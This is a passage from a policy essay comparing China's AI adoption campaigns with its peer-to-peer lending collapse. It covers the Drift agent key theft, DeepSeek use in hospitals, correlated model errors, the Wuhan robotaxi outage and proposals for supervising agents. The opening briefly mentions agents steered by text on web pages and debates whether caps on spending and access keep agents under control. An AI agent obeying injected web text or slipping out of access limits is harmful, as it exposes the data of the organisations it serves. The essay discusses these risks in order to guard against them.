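Google's threat researchers reported that in August 2025 attackers used stolen keys of Drift, an AI chat agent that companies connect to their customer databases, to copy data over about ten days. More than 700 organisations may have lost data. The attackers did not have to trick the AI, and could have used the keys of any other connected program in the same way, so the case is good evidence about the risk of standing access but weaker evidence about AI. Agents probably increase that risk, though, because people give them open-ended jobs that need wide access, and because an attacker can sometimes steer them with text on a web page, as China's emergency team warned about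 OpenClaw.

According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think American fears about agents escaping control are overstated because people can always cap an agent's spending, computing power and access. They have a point, but the caps work only if someone sets them and withdraws access when the job is over. The registration platform that Chinese agencies proposed in May 2026 would list agents' identities and declared capabilities, but not necessarily the accounts each copy can open.

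### The rush to install DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable language model that anyone could download and run for free. Hospitals adopted it within weeks. Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's top 100 hospitals and found 58 deployments in 48 of them by late June (*Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, 2025). The first came on 10 February, and 37 of the 58 were in place a month later. At least 300 hospitals nationwide were using DeepSeek's models by early March, according to The Star's *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* (2025). The AI Plus opinions cannot have started the rush because they came out that August, but the government had been using the slogan since its 2024 work report.

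In 35 of the 58 hospital deployments, the model was supposed to help with diagnosis, and in 23 it recommended treatment or medication. Only 21 of the hospitals' announcements mentioned testing before use, 13 gave results, and none explained how the hospital tested the model. Five named a risk, and one said that the doctor still had final responsibility.

The hospitals that published results reported that DeepSeek's diagnoses were 90% to 100% accurate. Academic studies that checked its diagnoses against known answers found 62% to 89% accuracy. The hospitals and the studies looked at different illnesses, so the gap does not prove that the hospitals exaggerated. The academic evidence is also limited, since most studies used simulated cases, the median test had 21 cases, and none examined a model that a hospital had installed. Hospitals may have tested more than they announced, so the survey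 is evidence of missing disclosure rather than harm.

Chinese medical researchers called Chinese hospitals' adoption of DeepSeek "too fast, too soon" in a commentary in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They warned that the model's plausible but wrong answers could create "substantial clinical risk". One expert asked The Wire China how anyone would "train, evaluate, test and survey" a model in a health care setting. Others were enthusiastic. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (Chen and Miao, 2025) describes a 40-fold gain in efficiency for patient follow-ups. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a doctor was furious when a patient used DeepSeek to question a treatment, but then looked it up and found that the guidelines had changed and the patient was right.

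How much harm gets through depends on how often doctors catch the model's mistakes. Suppose 300 hospitals each use it on 100 cases a day and it is wrong in a tenth of them. If doctors catch 80% of the errors, 600 a day get through, and if they catch half, 1,500 do. Doctors also make mistakes without AI, so the harm should be measured against what would happen without it. Nobody seems to have published that comparison or the share of AI suggestions that Chinese doctors accept without checking.

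Of the risks considered here, wrong diagnoses by AI are the most like bad loans, because they can look sound for years. If someone discovered that a model misreads a particular kind of case, every hospital that relied on it would have to go back through its records. The errors would then come to light together, though some would never be found.

Government offices also adopted AI. In February 2025 Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "AI civil servants" built on DeepSeek for tasks such as checking and drafting documents. Nobody appears to have surveyed government offices as Jiang, Wang and colleagues surveyed hospitals, so there is even less evidence about their use of AI. A wrong decision on a permit is usually easier to reverse than a wrong tumour diagnosis, provided the applicant can find out why the office refused the permit.

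### Many institutions, few models

Correlated failure means that many users fail at the same time because they depend on the same component. All 26 hospital deployments that named their version of DeepSeek used R1, so any blind spot in that model could affect all of them.

Sharing a component does not have to raise the average number of failures. Imagine 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. On average ten fail. If the failures are independent, the number is nearly always between about 4 and 17, and regulators can staff for it. If all 1,000 depend on one model that either works or doesn't, nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year everybody fails. The spread follows from a standard formula:

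standard deviation = √( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

Here *n* is the number of hospitals, *p* is each one's chance of failure, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). For these hospitals, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 3 when ρ is 0, 32 when it is 0.1, and 99 when it is 1. Even a weak correlation therefore makes the number of failures about ten times as variable from year to year. Testing one hospital's system cannot detect this, because the correlation doesn't change that hospital's own chance of failure.

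Buying from different suppliers may give less protection than it seems to. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and more answer choices, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. If the link between accuracy and shared errors still holds, today's much stronger models may be more alike than the ones in the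 study.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds a similar pattern in forecasts. On 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes are now known, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate at between 0.74 and 0.82. Some of this correlation is probably unavoidable, since an event that surprises one good forecaster tends to surprise the rest. Some of the questions may also have leaked into the models' training data.

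*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much correlation is too much depends on the baseline. Suppose two models each get 80 out of 100 questions right. If their mistakes were independent, they would be right together or wrong together on 68 questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But if 80 of the questions are easy and 20 are very hard, the models will match on all 100 just because of how difficult the questions are. Counting identical wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues did, partly avoids this problem, though a question can have one especially plausible wrong answer. The cause matters less to a supervisor than to a theorist, because if every model fails on the hard cases, a hospital cannot protect itself by switching to another.

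*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the theory to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a scoring system can be each firm's best choice and still leave society worse off than separate, less accurate judgements would. Kim and colleagues tested a related idea in hiring, using real résumés. Twenty simulated firms each interviewed their top-ranked quarter of applicants. With random rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none.

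Even 20 firms with perfect judgement and the same job to fill would all turn down the same 75% of applicants. Exclusion does damage when the shared judgement is wrong, and you can't tell from the exclusion rate alone whether it is. Peng and Garg, whose work Kim and colleagues discuss, argue that shared algorithms can benefit applicants on average, since those who get several offers can choose between them.

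Finance has gone furthest in trying to measure reliance on a few AI models. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, warned in October 2025 that generative AI in finance depends on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and pre-trained models. It proposed indicators of how critical each supplier is and how easily a bank could replace it. But the FSB (2025) found that regulators' monitoring was still at an early stage. According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the report lists dependence on outside suppliers and correlated market behaviour among the hardest things to monitor, because data are scarce.

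A year later, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reported a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found outside suppliers' AI in just over half of the systems that matter most to a firm. The figure would be more useful if we also knew how many of those systems depend on the same supplier. The European Central Bank published a study the same month. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the bank's economists found that banks using AI for different tasks can still share a risk through their suppliers, and asked for better data and stronger oversight of critical providers. These are warnings about exposure, and none describes a bank that failed because of a shared model.

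### Skills and fallbacks that lapse

People who stop doing a task get worse at it, and an organisation that never uses its manual procedure eventually has nobody who can run it. The best evidence from medicine is a study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (2025). Four Polish centres introduced AI that spots suspicious growths during colonoscopies, but their doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of patients examined without the AI. That is a fast decline, but the study, which covers 1,443 examinations, did not assign patients at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may explain some of it.

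This loss harms the patient, and only when the AI is unavailable. Until then, the hospital's results may look better than ever, so ordinary performance figures don't show that the fallback has lapsed.

Changing supplier is also a kind of fallback. According to Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a public service that leaves a cloud provider may have to rewrite its applications, move its data, replace the systems that identify users and monitor faults, rebuild any models it has adapted, and retrain its staff. Tran finds that published indicators for the United States, China and France largely do not measure whether leaving is possible in practice.

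A sudden crackdown could itself make all these fallbacks necessary at once. If China's government ordered hospitals to switch off a model overnight in response to a scandal, every hospital using it would need its old procedure the next morning. A poorly planned correction can do more harm the longer an institution has relied on AI.

### Idle computing centres

Cities competed to build AI computing centres after ChatGPT appeared, and by 2025 many had too few customers. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that Chinese media put the unused share of newly built capacity at up to 80%. In July, Reuters reported that some centres were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity and that officials were planning a national network to sell the surplus. The two estimates roughly agree, although neither comes from an official count. The glut arose partly because developers had built many centres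 in remote places to train models. Demand then moved towards running models for users, who get quicker answers from machines nearby. Use of AI has grown a great deal since, so customers are probably now using some of the empty capacity.

A subsidy can hide weak demand, just as a platform's guarantee hid defaults. Suppose a centre costs 1 billion yuan, its chips last five years, and running it costs 50 million yuan a year. It needs to earn 250 million a year to break even. If it would earn 400 million when full, it has to be about 63% full to do so. At 25% it earns 100 million, and a yearly grant of 150 million covers the shortfall. The city can then report a working AI centre. When the grant stops, the centre shuts down and its lenders are left with a claim on five-year-old chips. Cities copy one another's industrial policies, so many of these grants may run out at about the same time.

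Start-ups that depend on subsidies also pose a risk to their customers. If a clinic's supplier closes, the clinic is left with software that nobody repairs and that may still have access to patient records.

The FSB has also raised concerns about debt, though for AI investment in general and not China's idle centres. At a meeting in Basel in November 2026, its members noted that borrowing for AI had risen sharply and could lead to defaults if valuations or revenue disappoint, as 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026) reports. The comparison with P2P lending works best for debt, since lenders can refuse to renew their loans and the losses can be tied to specific dates. However, this debt endangers investors and public budgets, and only indirectly the people who use AI.

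### Where the comparison with loans breaks down

AI users can't start a run the way a bank's creditors can. A hospital that stops trusting its model and switches it off doesn't harm other hospitals, and usually reduces the total risk, unless it has lost its fallback.

For the same reason, inspection is less likely to cause harm with AI than it was with lending platforms. When a regulator exposed a shortfall on a lending platform, the news could start a run that made the platform fail. Telling 300 hospitals to recheck old diagnoses or cancel old permissions mostly makes them safer. Regulators do need to be careful about publishing a software flaw before there is a fix, because attackers read the notices too.

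Loans also had a due date, so someone eventually noticed the missing money. A wrong diagnosis or an unfair rejection has no such date, so the damage may stay scattered and never add up to a crisis. Scattered damage is less likely to destabilize the health system, but it harms patients just as much, and it doesn't create the pressure that finally made Beijing act on lending.

The most hopeful difference is that a supplier can repair software centrally, which nobody could do with bad loans. After the Drift theft, the companies involved cancelled all the agent's keys in one step. But central repair depends on how the product is installed. At least 37 of the 58 DeepSeek deployments ran on the hospital's own servers, where DeepSeek can't update them. A single cloud outage won't cut off all those hospitals, but they share any flaws in R1, and each must install its own fix.

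A central update can also cause failures. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

### One fault in every copy

P2P failures spread through fear over weeks, but a shared technical fault can strike every copy of a system in minutes, as it did in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. More than 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to AP (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their taxi had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with cars passing on both sides. One passenger saw a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Caixin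 Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m.

Driverless taxis use different technology from chatbots, but the AI Plus target also counts connected cars, and the event tests two common reassurances. The first is that operators can always switch the system off. Stopping is safe for a single car on a quiet street, but much less safe for a hundred cars at once on fast roads. The second is that people can step in. A rescue crew that can free ten cars an hour can easily handle the occasional breakdown, but would need ten hours to free a hundred cars.

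The cause of the Wuhan robotaxi stoppage is still uncertain. Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud system and stopped as a precaution. It also reports that several other drivers rear-ended them and that one passenger was stuck for nearly two hours. In June officials finished a draft national standard that would require a car to handle lost communications by itself.

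The government's response was quick and fairly limited. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported in April that it had stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, though Reuters could not confirm this at the time (The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). It was at least the second such pause after an incident involving Baidu (background in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). Some cities have since resumed issuing permits after a safety review (AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*).

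An attacker could cause the same kind of simultaneous failure deliberately, at a time of their choosing. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, wrote to the G20's finance ministers that cyber risk from the most advanced AI was the "most immediate concern" for the financial system. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that Bailey asked firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them, or a technology they share, at once. To prepare for that, firms need to know what went wrong elsewhere. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Apollo Go returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan in August, but that Baidu had still not published the cause of the stoppage by early September. Other operators therefore could not check whether their own cars had the same fault.

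## How to run an AI adoption campaign that keeps oversight in step

The deployment-first approach did great damage in Chinese peer-to-peer (P2P) lending, but there are serious arguments for it. A campaign that ignores them could be slow and unpopular without being much safer.

### The case for deploying first

Use reveals problems that testing misses. Certifiers approved eClinicalWorks' health records software, and a technician who worked with it in New York later found a fault they had missed. The median academic test of DeepSeek's diagnoses had 21 cases, fewer than a busy hospital sees in a morning. Learning from use works well when a failure shows quickly, somebody records it and the supplier can fix it. It works poorly for harms like the bad loans behind a platform's guarantee, which stayed hidden through years of heavy use.

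Delay also denies people benefits, as when Beijing closed the P2P platforms and small firms in China lost a source of credit. But this supports permitting a technology more than promoting it. A firm that buys an AI agent with its own money evidently expects it to be worth the price. A firm that buys one only because the city refunds 40% of the cost must value it at less than the full price, so society loses little if the subsidy is delayed, unless other people benefit too. Supporters of subsidies say others do benefit because early users teach later ones, but that happens only if somebody collects and publishes what the early users learn.

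Early rules may fit badly when they rely on guesses about how a product works or who would run it well. For example, China's internet regulator first wanted everything a chatbot generated to be true, and Shenzhen wanted a fifth of a lending platform's staff to work in IT. Officials can more safely decide early who is responsible for an agent and what records it must keep, because neither depends much on the agent's design.

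The British historian of science David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. A government can easily control a technology early on, but it knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Chinese regulators could easily have closed 50 small lending platforms in 2011, but they had little reason to. By 2018 they had many reasons to act, but closing the platforms meant unwinding over a trillion yuan of loans.

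Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse, which means taking small steps, building many small units instead of a few huge ones, keeping fixed costs low, and keeping more than one option open. He also warned of a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners build for a high forecast, consumers adjust to the extra supply, and demand rises to match. A 90% penetration target could have the same effect if cities build computing centres for it and then need users to fill them. Genus and Stirling infer from this work that states should avoid favouring chosen technologies with subsidies or tax breaks, which would rule out most diffusion campaigns.

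*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the dilemma is mild when a new product causes a familiar kind of harm. A new engine still emits known pollutants, so regulators know what to measure. The dilemma is severe for new kinds of harm, for harms that depend on how people behave, and for capabilities too broad to define. AI agents pose both kinds of problem. Stolen keys and excessive access are old problems with known remedies, so regulators can write rules for them early. But regulators can learn how far doctors defer to a model only by watching doctors use it.

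The article is fairly optimistic about late regulation. American controls on coal power came long after the plants were built, but estimated yearly deaths from the pollution still fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. However, late regulation works only if the damage does not cause a sudden collapse first, and P2P lending did collapse.

### What local pilots can teach

The other defence of deployment-first is that local pilots limit mistakes. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, studied 633 experiments that central ministries launched between 1980 and 2020. More than 80% took place in better-off areas. Local governments spent about 5% more on the policy area during a pilot, but not when the policy went national. Taking part in a pilot was associated with a much better chance of promotion only if the pilot succeeded.

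Beijing only partly allowed for these distortions. If a pilot county's land income doubled through luck, the policy it was testing became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national, although the windfall had nothing to do with how well the policy worked. In one reform, the government gave more than 1,100 counties greater control over their finances, starting with richer ones. Richer counties grew faster afterwards and poorer ones did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that extending the reform to the whole country would have had no net effect on growth.

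A successful AI pilot in Shenzhen is therefore a poor guide to how AI will work in a county hospital with one IT technician. The December 2026 urban governance guidelines provide for pilot cities and, Xinhua reports, aim for models that other cities can replicate by 2030. The ministries would learn more if they chose some of the pilot cities at random, poor ones included, and limited their budgets to what the rest of the country could afford. They would also have to announce failures, since Wang and Yang note that unsuccessful pilots usually just stop expanding.

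A local pilot contains mistakes only if the product stays in one place. P2P lending platforms took savings from everywhere, so their failures spread losses across the country, as Chen, Deakin and colleagues stress. A city can pilot an agent that runs the city's permit office, but if a supplier sells an agent online, the pilot has to limit the number of users instead of the area.

### Counting use that somebody supervises

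On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry announced a nationwide programme to help small firms adopt AI. By the end of 2028 the ministry wants to support 20,000 firms, hold 1,000 events that introduce them to suppliers, and develop 1,000 industrial agents, according to Xinhua's *中, 중소기업 AI 도입 추진...2028년 말까지 2만 개 이상 지원* (2026). Officials could meet all these targets without checking whether any of the agents works safely.

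The Chinese government has already lost money by counting this way. Between 2009 and 2015 it gave 33.4 billion yuan to makers of electric and other "new-energy" vehicles, based on the sales they reported. Caixin Global's *Beijing Recovers 2.3 Billion Yuan Amid Crackdown on Green-Car Subsidy Fraud* (2017) reports that investigators later found an estimated 10 billion yuan of fraud. Fortune (2016) reported that one company, Suzhou Gemsea, had invented almost all its production and sales.

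From 2017 the government paid subsidies only after officials had checked invoices and registrations, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation's *Adjustment to subsidies for new energy vehicles in China* (2017). Vehicles that were not privately owned, such as buses and taxis, also had to have driven 30,000 kilometres, and every new vehicle had to carry equipment that let the authorities monitor it. In 2017 the industry ministry rejected 30% of subsidy applications, up from 2% in 2016, according to Yicai Global. Common reasons were that vehicles were missing from the monitoring platform or had not been driven far enough. Some of these applications were probably careless rather than dishonest, but the ministry was clearly enforcing the rules.

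An AI campaign could count an agent as adopted only after six months of real work, with a log that a supervisor can read and a named person responsible for the agent. Paying for results tends to produce more of them. *Investment versus Output Subsidies* (Aldy, Gerarden and Sweeney, 2023) found that American wind farms with a construction subsidy produced 10% to 12% less power than they would have with an output subsidy. But an agent's output is harder to measure than electricity, and a city that paid per task would get many pointless tasks, so months of supervised use are a safer unit to pay for.

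The drawback is that firms wait longer for their money, which hurts the smallest firms most. Large companies object too. Geely and SAIC were among the carmakers whose applications failed, and the tighter rules reduced BYD's profits. Local officials would also see their totals fall, which is awkward while districts compete over how many agents they host, as Cheng observed.

### A supervisor before the subsidy

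According to Fortune (2026), in March 2026 Shenzhen's Longgang district offered grants of up to 10 million yuan to "one-person companies", whose founder is the only shareholder, and Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for advances in robotics and industry that used the OpenClaw agent. Central agencies did not outline who would supervise agents until May.

When Britain let savers hold peer-to-peer (P2P) loans tax-free from 2016, it took the safer course of limiting the tax break to platforms that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had already fully authorised. The FCA's *Statement on peer-to-peer applications for full authorisation* records that on 30 March 2016 the regulator had authorised eight firms and 86 more were waiting. Seven of the waiting firms held about 90% of the market, so the tax break at first reached only a small part of the industry.

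The big platforms could stay in business during the wait because firms with an older licence had interim permission to operate while the FCA considered their applications. The FCA expected this to take six to twelve months. Chinese platforms, by contrast, got stuck in a registration process they could not complete.

Even this order left two gaps. The FCA authorised FundingSecure, which later failed, so the protection depends on how well the regulator checks firms. The government's 2014 announcement of the tax break also attracted riskier borrowers two years before any loan could qualify. A government should therefore settle a product's legal category and its supervisor before it announces a subsidy, not just before it pays one. Ministers will dislike waiting, because a new subsidy is more appealing to announce than a new supervisor.

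An entry threshold keeps out suppliers who could not repair the harm they cause. Chinese lending platforms had no such threshold in their early years. The drawback is that thresholds favour large companies. When China tightened entry to electric carmaking in 2016, some leading local makers put off applying for the costly licences and spent the money on design, according to Fortune. In the United States, registration made peer-to-peer lending much safer but left only two large platforms open to ordinary savers.

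Setting requirements for products harms competition less than setting them for companies. From 2017, a battery electric car qualified for the Chinese subsidy only if it had a range of at least 100 kilometres and a battery that stored at least 90 watt-hours per kilogram, whoever made it. An equivalent rule for AI agents might require that the owner can limit an agent's access, read a record of its actions, stop it at once and cancel all its keys, which a two-person start-up can build. The testers would have to keep changing the test, or suppliers would prepare for it, as the health records vendor did with its 16 drug codes.

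### A register of deployments

Warning the users of a faulty agent requires knowing who they are. In August 2026 the industry ministry told every region to survey its AI service providers and keep files on them, with a target of 3,000 companies in a national pool by the end of 2027 (Chu 2026, *China launches special action to cultivate AI application service providers*). Those files would help a regulator find the company behind an agent, but not users such as clinics. The registration platform in the May opinions on agents is still only a proposal.

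An entry could be a short list of the user, the supplier, the model and its version, the accounts the agent can open, what it may do without approval, and the person responsible. If one version turned out to misread a certain kind of scan, a regulator could write that same day to every hospital that used it.

The vehicle monitoring platform is reasonable evidence that a register can work on a large scale when money depends on it. Firms will complain about the paperwork and about revealing how they work. They also have a fair security objection, since a list of which firms run which version would help attackers. The regulator should store those details separately. Filing should take minutes and need no approval, because approving every entry would recreate the queue that blocked the P2P platforms.

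### Matching growth to the number of inspectors

A city that subsidises AI agents for small firms might have 40 inspectors, each able to properly review 50 deployments a year. Together they could review every deployment each year if there were 2,000, but only one in five if there were 10,000 and one in 25 if there were 50,000. With 50,000, the average deployment would wait about 12 and a half years for its review.

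Suppose that one deployment in ten is high-risk because the agent can move money or change medical records. Suppose also that 20% of the high-risk deployments have a serious fault, compared with 2% of the others. (These rates are invented.)

| Deployments | Share reviewed | Serious faults | Found by reviewing at random | Found by reviewing high-risk ones first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100% | 76 | 76 | 76 |
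| 10,000 | 20% | 380 | 76 | 220 |
| 50,000 | 4% | 1,900 | 76 | 400 |

Without sorting, the inspectors find 76 faults a year no matter how large the campaign gets, so the city's figures would look steady while missed faults rose from zero to 1,824.

With 10,000 deployments, sorting them by risk lets the inspectors review all 1,000 high-risk ones and sample 11% of the rest, so they find 58% of the faults instead of 20%. With 50,000 deployments, 5,000 are high-risk. The inspectors can review only 40% of those and none of the rest, and they miss 1,500 faults.

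Sorting also depends on honest labels. If firms file a tenth of the high-risk agents as low-risk, a city with 10,000 deployments has 100 dangerous agents in the wrong group. The inspectors would have 1,100 reviews left for the 9,100 deployments in that group and would find about 12 of the 100. The city therefore needs some random reviews even when it could spend all its time on the high-risk group. If it reserves 500 a year for this, the number of deployments it can supervise is:

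largest number = (yearly reviews − random reviews) ÷ share that is high-risk = (2,000 − 500) ÷ 0.10 = 15,000

Above 15,000 agents, the city should stop subsidising new ones or hire more inspectors. To handle 50,000 agents it would need 110 inspectors, 70 more than it has. If each costs 300,000 yuan a year, the extra inspectors would cost 21 million yuan a year. That looks fairly cheap next to the subsidies, since ten or eleven firms could claim about as much under the maximum refund in Longgang's draft.

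Suppliers waiting in the queue and mayors with targets to meet would object to a cap. The most likely way to defeat it is to make each inspector do 200 quick reviews a year instead of 50 proper ones. The cap also limits only what the campaign adds, since firms can still buy agents with their own money, as many OpenClaw users did. Britain's tax break is the closest real example of such a cap, because subsidised lending could grow only as fast as the FCA authorised platforms. Britain avoided a general collapse in P2P lending, but the tax rule was only one of several reasons.

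### Sharing the loss

An official who subsidises AI agents gets credit for each launch and loses little if one fails. Similarly, cities that hosted peer-to-peer lending platforms gained jobs while savers in other provinces bore the losses. One remedy is for the city to deposit a tenth of its subsidy budget with the province, which would use the money to compensate people harmed by subsidised agents and return the remainder after two years.

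Mayors would object. Beijing might too, because in the AI Plus opinions the State Council asked officials to tolerate honest mistakes. Poor counties might choose not to take part. The scheme would also give officials a reason to hide failures, so the province should charge a city much less for a failure it reports promptly than for one someone else discovers.

This measure has the weakest evidence of all. The nearest parallel is in lending, where regulators made some surviving platforms finance part of each loan themselves, as Chen, Deakin and colleagues describe. That should give a platform a stake in whether the borrower repays, but a mayor would be under less pressure than a company because the money lost would be the city's.

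### Deciding in advance when to slow down

Chinese officials saw lending platforms failing in 2013 but had not agreed on a threshold for acting. A threshold is easier to agree on early, before anybody knows which companies it will hurt. Tran usefully proposes judging such arrangements by whether evidence of a problem can reach a body with the power to order a correction.

The random reviews in the inspection example could provide the trigger. Suppose the city expects 2% of its low-risk agents to have a serious fault, so that 500 random reviews should find about ten. It announces that if they find 20 or more, it will pause new subsidies until it knows why. If the true rate is still 2%, chance alone would cause a pause about once in 300 years. If the rate has risen to 5%, the reviews would lead to a pause nearly nine times in ten. The city should use its inspectors' findings rather than firms'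 own reports, because firms could prevent a pause by not reporting faults.

Ministries will object that a fixed trigger takes away their judgement, and some pauses will prove unnecessary. The electric vehicle subsidy used a milder version, with cuts on a timetable. In December 2016 the government announced that payments for cars and buses would fall by 20% for 2017 and 2018 and by another 20% for the next two years. Models that had accidents because of defects could lose some or all of their subsidy. Carmakers could plan for the scheduled cuts, whereas Ant's investors had two days' notice that the listing was off. But the 2016 schedule was the sixth adjustment to the subsidy since 2009, and companies will not rely on a timetable that the government keeps changing.

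### An orderly exit

Some agents and suppliers will fail however good the supervision is. When the British platform Collateral went into administration in February 2018, it had no clear plan for winding down its loans. The administrator it chose claimed the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had "tacitly approved" its policy, but in June the FCA persuaded a court to replace that administrator, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *FCA to clamp down on platform wind-down plans* (2018). Meanwhile, investors had to wait to learn who would collect their money.

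The FCA then examined other platforms' plans and reported in a *Dear CEO* letter that some had not properly considered how to keep their computer systems running and their technical staff in place during a closure. It also worried about platforms that earned most of their fees when they made a loan, because they would have little income once new lending stopped. The FCA strengthened its rules on these plans in 2019 and gave platforms until 9 December to comply.

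A city that pays AI suppliers a single grant for each installation puts them in the same position. If the city spreads the payment over the years of use, suppliers still have some income and a reason to keep repairing the software after sales dry up. The exit plan should also specify who cancels the agent's access and how the user gets its records back.

These arrangements tie up money that a start-up would rather spend on growth. British experience also shows that companies write poor plans if nobody reads them. The user needs a plan as well. A clinic could turn off its agent for one day every three months and work by the old procedure. It would lose a little time but learn whether its staff still knew how to work without the agent.
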